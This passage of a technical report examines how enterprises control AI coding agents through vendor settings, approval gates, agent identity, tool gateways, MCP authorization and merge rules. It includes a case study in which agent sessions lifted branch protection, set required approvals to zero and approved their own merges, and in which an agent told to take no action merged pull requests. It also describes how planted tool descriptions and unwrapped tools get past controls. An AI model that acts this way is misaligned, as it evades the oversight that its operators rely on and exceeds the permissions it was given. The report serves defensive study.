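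Even one vendor's settings may not apply to all of its products. In July, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's central settings to its desktop app and cloud agent and warned that governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface". The plugin rules apply to the cloud agent, but the ban on bypass mode applies only to the interactive products. Companies can also run Claude and Codex on GitHub's platform, and GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* notes that restricting Copilot's cloud agent does not restrict the other two.

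Administrators also need to know what happens when an agent can't fetch its settings. Claude Code normally uses the last copy it fetched. If the machine has never fetched one, according to Anthropic, Claude Code starts without the server's settings but still applies any stored on the device. As of June, Codex also continued without its cloud requirements if the fetch failed and it had no valid copy. Claude Code has an option to refuse to start instead, and Anthropic can itself require an organisation's settings before a session begins. The developer then can't use the agent if the machine can't reach Anthropic's server. That restriction is justified for a destructive tool, but a company can avoid most of the problem by storing the policy on each device.

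A developer with administrator rights can still edit a policy stored on the device, at least until the management software restores it. Anthropic also points out that its settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't restrict a developer who calls the same model from another tool.

### When a pause does not stop the action

Approval prompts and stop buttons are useful only if a paused or cancelled agent does nothing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The first tests replaced the language model with scripted steps, so any failure had to come from the framework.

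| What an operator would expect | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| No action takes effect while an approval is pending | All five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Resuming a run does not repeat a completed action | Both versions of LangGraph, out of five frameworks tested |
| No action takes effect after a cancellation | All six, in at least one configuration |
| No action takes effect after a timeout | Three of six; in a fourth, the caller had to wait past the deadline while the action finished |

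CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. In the other five, the pause held back one branch of the agent's work while another action from the same step went ahead, so a rejection came too late to stop that action. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in the Python version of LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did. Because the pattern was so consistent, a faster reviewer would not have helped.

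With live models in control, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44 per cent for GPT-4o, 19 per cent for Llama 3.3, 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Khan chose tasks likely to trigger the fault and the models are no longer the newest. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models mostly made their changes one at a time, although GPT-4o sometimes requested two consequential changes together. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults, such as repeated actions and cancelled runs that continued, but none described an action that took effect while the user was still deciding. The fault is therefore well established, but its frequency in real deployments is unknown.

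Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate process outside the framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate, and the tool acts only if it receives a release. SoundGate does four things:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- It keeps refusing an action that someone has rejected.
- It refuses to release the same action twice.
- It refuses everything further from a cancelled run.

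In the same 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, no action took effect during a pause. In the benchmark, the check added about a millisecond per change. If SoundGate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the action.

These controls apply only to actions that tools submit to SoundGate. A tool that nobody has wrapped can bypass SoundGate, which then fails Anderson's "always invoked" condition. Khan tested two ways of making the operating system block a tool's network connections to anything except SoundGate. Neither covers writes to shared files, communication between processes on the same machine, or shared memory. An additional filter on system calls blocked all three in a test, but an organisation has to add it, and control over any channel it leaves out depends on developers remembering to use the wrapper. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released, or assess whether the person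 who approved it made a good decision.

### Giving an agent its own identity

A credential is a different kind of control because the service an agent connects to checks it. NIST's post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, instead of a borrowed login or a long-lived key. It names two existing standards to build on. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives running software an identity. OAuth 2.0 governs the tokens that applications present to one another, and its extension RFC 8693 defines how to exchange one token for another.

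Suppose an engineer in the invented firm asks a coding agent to read a table in the test database.

1. **Registration.** The firm has already recorded how to recognise the agent when it runs, for example by its container image and operating-system account, and has assigned it a name.
2. **Workload attestation.** The agent's runtime asks a local component of SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, for an identity. It presents no password. SPIRE gets the facts about the requesting process from the operating system or container platform and compares them with the firm's record.
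3. **A short-lived identity.** If the facts match, SPIRE issues a signed document that contains the agent's name and expires in, say, an hour. The runtime gets a new one before then.
4. **Token exchange.** The runtime sends two tokens to the firm's authorisation server, which the firm has configured to trust SPIRE's signatures. The *subject token* represents the engineer and the *actor token* represents the agent. The request also names the test database and asks for read access. The server checks both tokens against its policy and returns a new one, which names both parties and is good only for reading that database for ten minutes.
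5. **Use.** The database, or a gateway in front of it, checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the permitted access before it answers.

The access in the new token should satisfy

access ⊆ (engineer's permissions) ∩ (agent's permissions).

This prevents the confused deputy problem in the salary example, because a user without access can no longer get it through an agent that has broad access. RFC 8693 defines the messages but leaves this policy to the authorisation server, so the firm has to configure it. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. The firm should avoid this option because it leaves the agent out of the delegation chain.

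A token that expires after ten minutes gives a thief little time to use it. NIST also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

Attestation identifies the program but not the text its model has read, so an agent misled by a malicious web page still passes. It also works less well on laptops, where agents often run under the developer's own account. If the firm's record lists only the account, every other program the developer runs will match it too. NIST adds that local agents make it hard to keep a central register of identities.

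No official guide to putting these parts together is finished, but the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, proposed one in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) listed SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP among the standards to try and asked for advice on problems the standards leave open, such as how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The first phase would cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources.

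The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). That notice, for a conference session on 10 November, still called the project "planned". The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. An organisation can adopt the standards now, but no supplier can truthfully claim to follow the NCCoE's guide for agent identity, because the practice guide that the proposal promised hasn't been published yet.

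### Coverage, bypass risk and accountability

Suppose that the invented firm's managed agents (those that receive its central settings) take 4,500 of the 10,000 weekly actions. Controls on agents then cover 45 per cent of these actions. The other 5,500 come from unregistered agents, agents in vendors' clouds and the bot that updates outside software. The firm's 40 engineers also change the same systems by hand, and the 10,000 actions don't include their work.

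Coverage weighted by harm could be anywhere from 14 to 82 per cent. It is 14 per cent if all 4,500 actions are database and web calls with a weight of 1, since the firm's weighted total is 32,500. It is 82 per cent if they include every cloud command and every pull request. Most of the difference comes from the 400 cloud commands, so the firm could raise coverage a lot by giving cloud credentials only to managed agents, even if it brought no more agents under management.

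The risk of bypass varies more among controls placed on each agent than between these controls and those placed elsewhere. An instruction can fail whenever the model misinterprets it or planted text overrides it. A permission rule fails if the command takes an unexpected form, and a central setting fails if it never reaches the machine. A firm with agents from three vendors has to track three sets of these weaknesses, and each product update may change one of them.

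Controls placed on each agent work best for accountability. Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed. Codex can also export the user's prompt, each approval decision, the results of tool calls and the network requests it allowed or blocked. When OpenAI's security software flags something unusual that Codex has done, the company uses these records to help determine whether the user asked for it. A gateway or a database would record only the final call. But the Codex records cover only one vendor's agent, so the firm would have to combine them with two other vendors' logs to follow a task that passed between agents.

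Controls placed on an agent sit next to the model they restrict, and a misled model may work against them. This is a good reason not to rely on instructions, but it is much less of a problem for sandboxes and per-agent credentials, which hold even when the model is misled. The operating system blocks a forbidden write whatever the reason for it, and a token for the test database can't be used to delete the production one. Neither sandboxes nor credentials can prevent misuse of the access they do allow, such as sending customer records to an approved website.

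Credentials can also restrict software other than the managed agents. If the firm's database accepts only tokens from the exchange, an unregistered agent with an old password cannot get in, and neither can an engineer's forgotten script. This requires changing the database, rather than any agent, so that it no longer accepts the old passwords.

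## Controls placed at tools and the services behind them

A check at a tool applies to every agent that uses the tool, whichever vendor made the agent, so a company with agents from three vendors can write one rule for its database instead of three. The check can run in a gateway in front of the tools, inside the service that does the work, or in both. It has less information to work with than a check in the agent runtime.

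### One database call through a gateway

Suppose an engineer at the invented firm asks a coding agent why a customer's order failed. The agent calls a tool named `read_rows` to read the customer's last 20 orders.

1. **Authenticate the agent and the user.** The gateway checks the agent's identity and the engineer's login. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway in production that keeps the user's token itself. The agent's software gets only a session handle, which the gateway matches to the token on each call.
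2. **Look up the tool.** The gateway finds `read_rows` in its register of approved tools. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) also hides any tool that the agent's role doesn't allow. It checks the role again when a call arrives, because a model can still name a tool that was never on its list.
3. **Check the arguments.** The tool's schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts, allows a table name, a customer number and a row limit. The gateway rejects a call that contains anything else.
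4. **Ask the policy decision point.** The gateway sends it the agent, the user, the tool and the arguments. The answer is to allow the call, refuse it or hold it for approval.
5. **Attach a credential.** The gateway adds a database credential that the agent never receives. This is credential brokering.
6. **Forward the call.** The database runs the query, and the gateway returns the rows to the agent.
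7. **Log it.** The record contains both identities, the arguments and the decision.

The policy behind step 4 can be very short:

```
read_rows:       allow if the user may read this table
                 and the limit is 1,000 rows or fewer
delete_rows:     refuse
any other tool:  refuse
```

It is short because the firm gave reading and deleting separate tools. If one tool accepted any SQL, the language of database commands, the gateway would have to work out what each request does. That is hard to do reliably, because a request that starts with a read can also contain a second statement that deletes a table, or call a stored function that does. The firm should also give `read_rows` a read-only database account, so that the database blocks any deletion that gets past the gateway.

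Designs differ in how much of the access decision the gateway makes. Kumar and colleagues have the gateway control who may reach a tool and the service control which records each person may access. This works if the gateway forwards a credential that represents the user. If it uses a shared service account instead, the service grants every user the same access. In that case, the gateway confirms that the user may act through the account before it attaches the shared credential. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would get the account's full access, which is the same flaw the Tymshare compiler had.

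*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, puts more of the decision in the gateway. The gateway sends the arguments of a tool call to the policy engine as well, because whether the call is harmful often depends on them. A tool that sets how many copies of an application run is harmless when the number is five but causes an outage when it is zero.

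### Making the gateway hard to avoid

A gateway is hard to bypass when the service accepts connections only from the gateway and the agents hold no credentials for the service. Each restriction limits the damage if the other fails. If the database refuses connections from laptops, an agent that finds an old database password on a laptop can't use it from there, and an agent that reaches the database some other way still can't log in without a password. At PocketOS, the agent had both a credential and a network route to the service.

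In the invented firm, the database setting described earlier would stop the 1,000 direct calls a week, even if nobody found all the stored passwords, because it admits only the gateway and the deployment machine. Services on the public internet don't always offer such a setting. For those that don't, the firm would depend on removing the credentials, perhaps along with network rules that force traffic through the gateway.

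The Kubernetes architecture uses both arrangements. The agents have no network route to the API server, the component that receives every request to change the system. Small tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials instead. This makes an emergency stop simple. If someone revokes an agent's identity at the gateway, the agent can't change anything, even if its program is still running.

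*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) lists what a gateway for a tool protocol such as MCP does not cover: direct web requests, raw database connections, local files and shell commands. Someone reviewing a gateway could try each of these from an agent's machine.

Agents can also bypass a gateway through older tool servers. Before Kumar and colleagues' organisation had a gateway, each team had set up its own MCP servers, some with no authentication and others with a single key shared by all callers. Kumar and colleagues found that getting every team to use the gateway was harder than the cryptography. Agents can still use a server's old access route until its team shuts that route off.

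### Checks inside the service

A database or cloud provider can also apply permissions, limits and delays itself. These checks have wider reach than a gateway's but are usually based on less information.

| | Tool gateway | Check inside the service |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' database calls covered in the invented firm | 5,000 of 6,000 a week | All 6,000 |
| People and unregistered agents | Only if they use the gateway | Covered, since they must connect to the service |
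| What it knows about the caller | The agent and the user | Usually just the account that the credential belongs to |
| Main way round it | A direct connection with a stored credential | An account with enough rights to change the rule |
| Who has to set it up | One team, for all tools | The owner of each service, if the service supports it |

Railway's 48-hour delay is a check of this kind. Once Railway extended it to the API, it applied to deletions by people, scripts and agents, without anyone having to tell them apart.

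In the Kubernetes architecture, the API server deliberately repeats some of the gateway's rules. It blocks agents from deleting applications or reducing them to zero copies. The gateway can block these requests earlier and has more information about them, but the API server's rule still applies if an agent gets past the gateway with a stolen token.

A rule like this has to name the right accounts. Podala Narasimha's sample rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the system. A call through the gateway normally arrives under the tool server's account, which is in a different section, so the sample would not match it. According to the architecture's list of components, the rules should cover tool accounts too. But someone who copied only the sample would be protected against a stolen agent token and not against a faulty gateway.

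A service can base access decisions on both the user and the agent if it accepts tokens that name both, such as those from the token exchange described earlier. Many databases support only accounts and passwords. For these, the firm can at least create a separate account for each tool or agent, so that the database's log shows which one made each call instead of listing 5,000 calls by "gateway".

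The gateway's log is better for accountability because it covers agents from all vendors in the same format. Kumar and colleagues could use one query to answer a security review's question about what every agent had done for every user in the past month. They don't report how many calls the gateway refused or how much delay it added.

### Which designs have test results

The Kubernetes architecture is a proposal. Podala Narasimha compares it on paper with ten kinds of threat and suggests experiments, such as switching off the upper layers to see whether the lower ones still prevent the harm, but reports no block rates or delays.

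AARM is also a proposal. It specifies what a conforming system must do, including being able to defer an action when it lacks the information to decide. It also compares four places to put the check. It rates a gateway as highly resistant to bypass but limited in context, and a hook inside the agent's program as having full context but only medium resistance. A monitor in the core of the operating system is rated the hardest to bypass but has no context. For a hook run by the agent's vendor, resistance and context both depend on the vendor. These ratings are Errico's judgement, not test results.

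Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built and tested a system. A hook in the agent's program catches each tool call and waits while a separate server examines it. The server extracts all the text in the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies the organisation's policies. High-risk calls wait up to five minutes for a person to decide.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or less for 99 per cent of calls. A model typically takes a second or more to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

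The perfect block rate is weaker evidence than it appears. The 48 attacks came from published collections of known techniques, which the patterns were designed to catch. Even if they had been a random sample of all attacks, blocking every one would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. The database patterns also describe SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts their own commands into a query. They don't cover a plain deletion, so the firm would still need a rule such as the `delete_rows` line above.

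The false alarms matter more in practice. At the test's rate of 1.2 per cent, the invented firm would get 60 false alarms a week from the 5,000 calls through its gateway. Its own rate would probably be higher, because all six false alarms in the test came from legitimate SQL queries, and the test also included file reads and text processing, which caused none.

An agent can also avoid Aegis's check by starting another program, a weakness Aegis shares with controls placed on each agent. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls made outside the program that contains the hook.

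*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing the kind of gateway described here. Liu built a gateway with access checks in the service behind it, and a single central program that performs the same checks. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. This suggests that the choice of checks matters more than whether one or two programs perform them, although Liu wrote both systems and the test cases.

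Liu also ran 24 tasks with a live DeepSeek model and planted instructions. The attacks succeeded four times without controls and never with either system in place. The permissions in this test were strict because Liu derived them from a reference solution to each task, so they could also refuse a legitimate variation on that solution. Looser permissions would have let four real attacks through. An organisation that writes permissions for open-ended work, without a reference solution, should expect to block more legitimate actions and let more attacks through.

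### Tools that change after approval

An MCP server publishes a name, a description and a schema for each tool, and its developer can change any of them after someone has approved the tool. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so instructions planted in a new description can influence what the model does. Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull".

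A legitimate update can also give an agent more power. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a user's computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose the shell (command interpreter) that would run it. Every old call still worked, but a rule written for one shell could no longer determine what a command might do.

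Tools on MCP servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6 per cent of servers' original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. A scanner that watches only the official MCP registry will miss most of the relevant changes, because the registry's descriptions are short summaries of whole servers, not the tool descriptions that models read. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that only 3.3 per cent of these summaries changed within 30 days.

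The usual defence is to pin the tool by hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if any character does. The gateway stores the hash of the tool's definition at approval and compares it with the hash of the current definition. In the Kubernetes architecture, the gateway blocks a server whose hash has changed until someone reviews it.

Few agent programs ask for new approval when a tool begins to accept more. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that did. VS Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name. They couldn't determine how Claude Desktop and Cursor behave. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published defences for MCP and found that most protect the tool itself, while few protect the supply chain that delivers it.

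Pinning takes attention. Ameur and colleagues compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 public servers over 21 months. Their counts exclude newly added tools, which need approval under every rule.

| When the rule asks for new approval | Requests | What it lets through without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | The above, and rewritten descriptions |
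| The new schema might permit something the old one did not (SchemaCaps) | 645 | The above, and changes that only narrow the schema |
| Old calls would stop working | 617 | Changed behaviour, rewritten descriptions, and 412 schema changes that let the agent do more |

The SchemaCaps rule requires approval about a third as often as full pinning and still catches every change in the study that widened a schema. Of the 412 such changes that the last rule missed, at least 76 added or widened an argument with real consequences, such as one that sets where data goes. These changes were concentrated in a few servers.

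Full pinning is still the better choice for servers from outside the company, because planted instructions arrive in descriptions, which SchemaCaps ignores. It also adds little work if the gateway does the check. At the study's average rate, ten servers would produce about 24 requests a month, though the real number may be higher because the study sampled at most 20 releases of each server. One person can read 24 requests a month, but if each of the invented firm's 40 engineers received them separately, most would probably just click "allow".

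A hash of a tool's definition can't reveal a change in what the server does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports releases with matching definitions that treated the same call differently. It also shows the harm a change in behavior can cause, using two versions of GitHub's MCP server whose definitions do differ. If a request to create a code repository doesn't say whether it should be private, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. If an agent prepares the request for version 1.4 and the company then returns to version 1.3, the code becomes public.

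A gateway policy can prevent the GitHub problem by refusing any request that omits the setting, because both versions follow the setting when it is included. More generally, a company can run the tool server itself at a fixed version. The Kubernetes architecture does this by pinning the server's software as well as its definitions. If a vendor hosts the server, the company has to rely on the vendor and on checks in the service behind the server.

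### The July 2026 MCP authorization rules

A new version of the MCP specification took effect on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, so the specification's access rules affect many tools.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token with every request to a server that follows its rules, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. When requesting a token, the client must name the server it is for, as Model Context Protocol (2025) already required. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids servers from passing a client's token on to another service. A gateway acts as a server to the agent, so under this rule it needs a separate credential for each service behind it, which requires some form of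 credential brokering.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes two new rules for clients. If a login response names the authorisation server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it contacted. The client also must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. Both rules make it harder for a malicious server to obtain tokens that belong to an honest one.

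The new version of MCP also requires web requests to state the method and the name of the tool in their headers, so a gateway can sort calls without reading the whole request. The gateway still has to check that the headers match the contents, or a deletion could pass as a read. The new version also removes sessions. AARM's gateway uses a session identifier to connect an agent's current action with its earlier ones, so a gateway that relied on MCP's identifier for this now has to create its own.

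The specification leaves much to the organisation. Authorisation is optional, and the rules for it don't apply to a local server that exchanges text directly with the agent's program on the same machine. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment, where the agent may be able to read them too. A client can state its name, but Liu points out that the name only describes the client and doesn't authenticate it.

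The security vendor Tigera reviewed the draft before release, and its *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) lists agent identity, authorisation of each request, delegation and audit as still outside the specification. A token on every request shows that the client may use the server, and sometimes for what kind of work, but not whether this agent should delete this table for this user. Podala Narasimha notes that MCP also has no standard for signed and versioned tool definitions, which would make pinning easier. A supplier's statement that its product follows the MCP authorisation rules is therefore about how it handles tokens, and the buyer still has to ask who checks the tool arguments.

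### General tools, combined calls and stored credentials

A gateway can control a call only as precisely as the tool describes it. The invented firm could reach the 94 per cent weighted coverage calculated earlier by moving its cloud commands behind the gateway, but that figure would overstate the gateway's control if the firm used a single tool that runs any cloud command. The gateway would then receive a piece of text, perhaps a script that makes dozens of changes, and could not reliably determine what the text would do.

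Separate tools for listing, restarting and resizing servers would give the gateway a specific action to check. Someone has to build and maintain these tools, and they will not cover every task. For the other tasks, the firm can hold each free-form command for approval and use a cloud credential that doesn't permit deletion. A shell tool is likewise better confined by a sandbox than by a gateway that tries to interpret commands.

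Permitted calls can also combine to cause harm, as in the earlier example of customer records sent to a website. Errico, like Kaptein and colleagues, would judge each call by taking into account the sensitive data the agent has already read. This is difficult to do precisely because the model may summarise or rephrase the data before sending it. In Liu's experiments, permissions for individual calls stopped unauthorised writes but couldn't detect sensitive text in a message to an approved destination. Limits on the whole session stopped such leaks, but only by also blocking unrelated work.

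Liu had more success with sealed reads, in which the tool returns a reference to the data instead of the data itself. The agent can pass the reference to another tool but can't open it, so the system can still identify what is being sent and check the destination. In the tests, this blocked every leak of referenced data and didn't affect unrelated tasks. Sealed reads suit jobs such as moving a file from one system to another, but they don't help if the agent has to read the data to do its work or can get the text another way.

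The last difficulty is that the more work passes through a gateway, the more damage its compromise or failure can do. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe stores users' tokens and the keys to service accounts, and Errico warns that an attacker who controls the enforcement system can undo all its guarantees. If the invented firm moved its cloud commands and direct database calls behind the gateway, it would control routes that carry 80 per cent of the potential harm by weight. An outage could also stop all the work on those routes at once.

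The Kubernetes architecture reduces this risk by leaving the service credentials with the tool servers, each of which has its own account with few permissions. An intruder in the gateway could still send calls to those servers, but could do only what their tools allow. If the invented firm's tools can list, restart and resize cloud servers, the intruder could cause an outage but couldn't delete the cloud servers, because none of the tools has a credential that permits it.

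## Controls placed at merge and deployment

Most lasting changes to a company's software have to enter its main branch before they run in production. A rule on that branch applies to agents from every vendor, to engineers who work by hand and to the bot that updates third-party software, and nobody has to install anything on their machines. Checks can also take longer here than at a tool, because a pull request can wait an hour while tests run and somebody reads the whole change, whereas a database query has to finish within seconds.

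### From pull request to main branch

Suppose a coding agent in the invented firm changes how the application calculates delivery charges. The firm's merge gate has five parts.

1. **Protected branch.** The code host refuses direct changes to the main branch, so the agent has to open a pull request. On GitHub, administrators are exempt unless the firm extends the rule to them.
2. **Required tests.** The tests run on one exact revision, which the host identifies by a hash. If the agent adds another commit, the hash changes and the tests have to run again.
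3. **Non-author approval.** An account other than the one that opened the pull request has to approve it, and the host can dismiss the approval if the code changes afterwards. An optional rule requires someone other than the last person to push code to approve that push. Otherwise, a reviewer could add code to a colleague's pull request and then approve it.
4. **Code owners.** A file in the repository lists who must approve changes to particular paths. The firm might name the payments team for delivery charges and the platform team for the files that define the tests.
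5. **Merge queue.** Two changes can each pass the tests alone and still fail together, as Cox (2022), in *Submitting Changes*, points out. For example, one may rename a function while the other adds a call to it under the old name. A queue tests each change together with the main branch and the changes ahead of it, and merges it only if the combination passes.

The code host enforces these rules on its own servers, so they still apply to an agent that ignores its instructions or never received the firm's central settings. A developer can't switch them off without administrator rights on the repository. The risk of bypass therefore depends mainly on who has those rights and which branches the rules cover.

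### Plans, admission control and signed builds

Reviewers at a merge gate read the text of a change, which doesn't always show what the change will do to running systems. Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in files, a practice called infrastructure as code, and use a tool such as Terraform to make the real systems match. The tool first produces a plan that lists what it will create, change and destroy. Some properties of a database can't change while it exists, so a one-line edit may cause the tool to delete the database and create a new one, and reviewers can see the deletion only in the plan.

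A reviewer should approve a saved plan, and the tool should then apply exactly that plan. If the tool calculates a new plan after approval, the systems may have changed and the new plan may make changes the reviewer didn't approve. An automatic rule can also block any plan that destroys a production database, even if somebody approved it.

The invented firm's 400 weekly cloud commands currently reach the cloud provider without passing any check that can read them. With plan approval, the firm could take the cloud credentials away from its agents and have them propose infrastructure changes as pull requests. The merge gate and the plan check would then cover up to 71 per cent of the potential harm by weight, compared with the 9 per cent that the merge gate covers now. Review adds delay, and an agent that needs to restart a failed server can't wait for it, so the firm could let agents restart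 servers through the tool gateway and require pull requests only for lasting changes.

Kubernetes has its own gate, admission control. The API server first checks who sent a request and whether that account may make it. Admission control then examines the request's contents and can modify or reject it before the server stores the change. A rule might accept only containers from the firm's own registry, and it would apply equally to engineers, agents and deployment pipelines. Requests that only read data don't go through admission control. If the rules run in a separate service, the firm must also choose whether Kubernetes refuses the affected requests or lets them through unchecked when that service is down.

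Google's Binary Authorization for Borg can make deployment depend on controls applied at merge. Borg is the system that starts and manages programs in Google's data centres. Before Borg runs a program, the check compares evidence of how the program was made with a policy for that service. The policy can require that the source code passed review and that Google's own build system produced the program from it. Under that policy, a program that an engineer or an agent built on a laptop would fail, even if its source code were identical to the reviewed code. Staff can override the check in an emergency, which leaves a record for later review. Other organisations can build a similar check with attestations, for which SLSA and in-toto provide standard formats.

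| Gate | What it examines | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge gate | The text of a change and its test results | Deploying code that never entered the protected branch |
| Infrastructure plan approval | What the tool will create, change and destroy | Sending commands straight to the cloud provider |
| Kubernetes admission control | The contents of each request to change the system | Changing the cloud servers that Kubernetes runs on |
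| Binary Authorization for Borg | Evidence of how a program was made | Using the emergency override, or getting a harmful change through review |

A company can close the first of these routes by requiring evidence at deployment that a change was merged, and the second by taking away the credentials. Stopping a harmful change from passing review is harder, because even a perfect chain of signed evidence only shows that the change was approved.

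### The Bashi study

An approval from a second account is evidence that a second person judged the change only if accounts correspond to people. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a team where they did not. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customers' data, and had chosen to use approval from an account other than the author's as evidence that a second person accepted each change.

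Bashi's engineering team consisted of Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. All these sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which also had permission to change the branch protection. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that Bashi merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84 per cent) with agents, 229 because they had explicit markers and the rest because they came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly every pull request.

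GitHub's settings alone could not establish whether the gate had worked, since somebody might have switched it off for a few minutes. Manji therefore recalculated the result for each merge from GitHub's records. If *h* is the last revision of a pull request and *t* the time of the merge, the merge had to meet two conditions:

- An account other than the author's approved *h* before *t*, and that approval was still the reviewer's latest word and had not been dismissed.
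- The latest run of the required test on *h* to start before *t* also finished successfully before *t*.

This calculation took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run it every week. The results below leave out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies.

| Period at Bashi | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
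| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

During setup, the usual problem was a missing approval. The required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges.

The perfect score in the enforced period does not show that a person reviewed every merge. For 71 of the 263 merges (27 per cent), the only valid approval was one that an agent session submitted from Manji's account. Markers show that an agent also worked on the change in 57 of those 71 merges. GitHub still recorded an author and a separate approver, as it would have for two people.

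Manji made some of these decisions personally and left others to the sessions, but kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out how many of the 71 merges were made without a person deciding. By the cutoff, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. The engineers approved the other 192 merges through their own accounts, but one of them reported using agents to draft reviews, so the 27 per cent doesn't include every approval in which an agent took part.

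The agents could suspend the approval rule they worked under because the lead's account could administer the repository. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, merged nine pull requests with the help of its subagents, and restored it after a little over two hours. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the number ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency change, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it afterwards. In the transition period, 17 merges into the main or production branch failed to meet both conditions. Thirteen received an approval afterwards, and four never did.

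On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the merge script was the only check. It read each pull request's combined status instead of the required test's result on the last revision, and recorded four merges as passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may not have been at fault. The team has since corrected the script, and GitHub's enforcement would now catch the same mistake.

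Agents had built a redesign of the user interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below. Only the bottom one targeted the main branch. On 14 October, a session ran one command that merged the other seven in 58 seconds, one after another, each into the pull request below it. Each merge changed the pull request that received it, so for six of the seven, the engineer's approval applied to an older revision, and tests on the new revision started only 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. GitHub didn't block the merges because Bashi protected only its main and production branches.

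The merge gate still applied to the stack of changes. By the time the combined change (1,325 lines in 56 files) reached the main branch, GitHub had dismissed the old approval, and the merge went ahead only after a new approval and a passing test. Manji considers this a reasonable design. But the engineer had to approve the whole change after approving its eight parts separately, and the records can't show how closely anyone read the final version.

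Between 21 September and 8 October, Manji's team wrote 45 standing corrections to agents' behaviour in files that later sessions would read. A technical mechanism fully enforced 3 of them and partly enforced another 7. The remaining 35 were only text instructions. This split is approximate, because a model helped to classify the corrections and nobody checked the classification independently. Instructions had failed to prevent a merge in August, when an agent explicitly told to research, report and take no action merged two pull requests. The team learned of it from a routine query.

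The two engineers also answered five questions about their reviews, and neither claimed to read and understand every changed line. One engineer's agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to approve. That engineer had approved two pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and both merged before anyone met the precondition. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead of approving.

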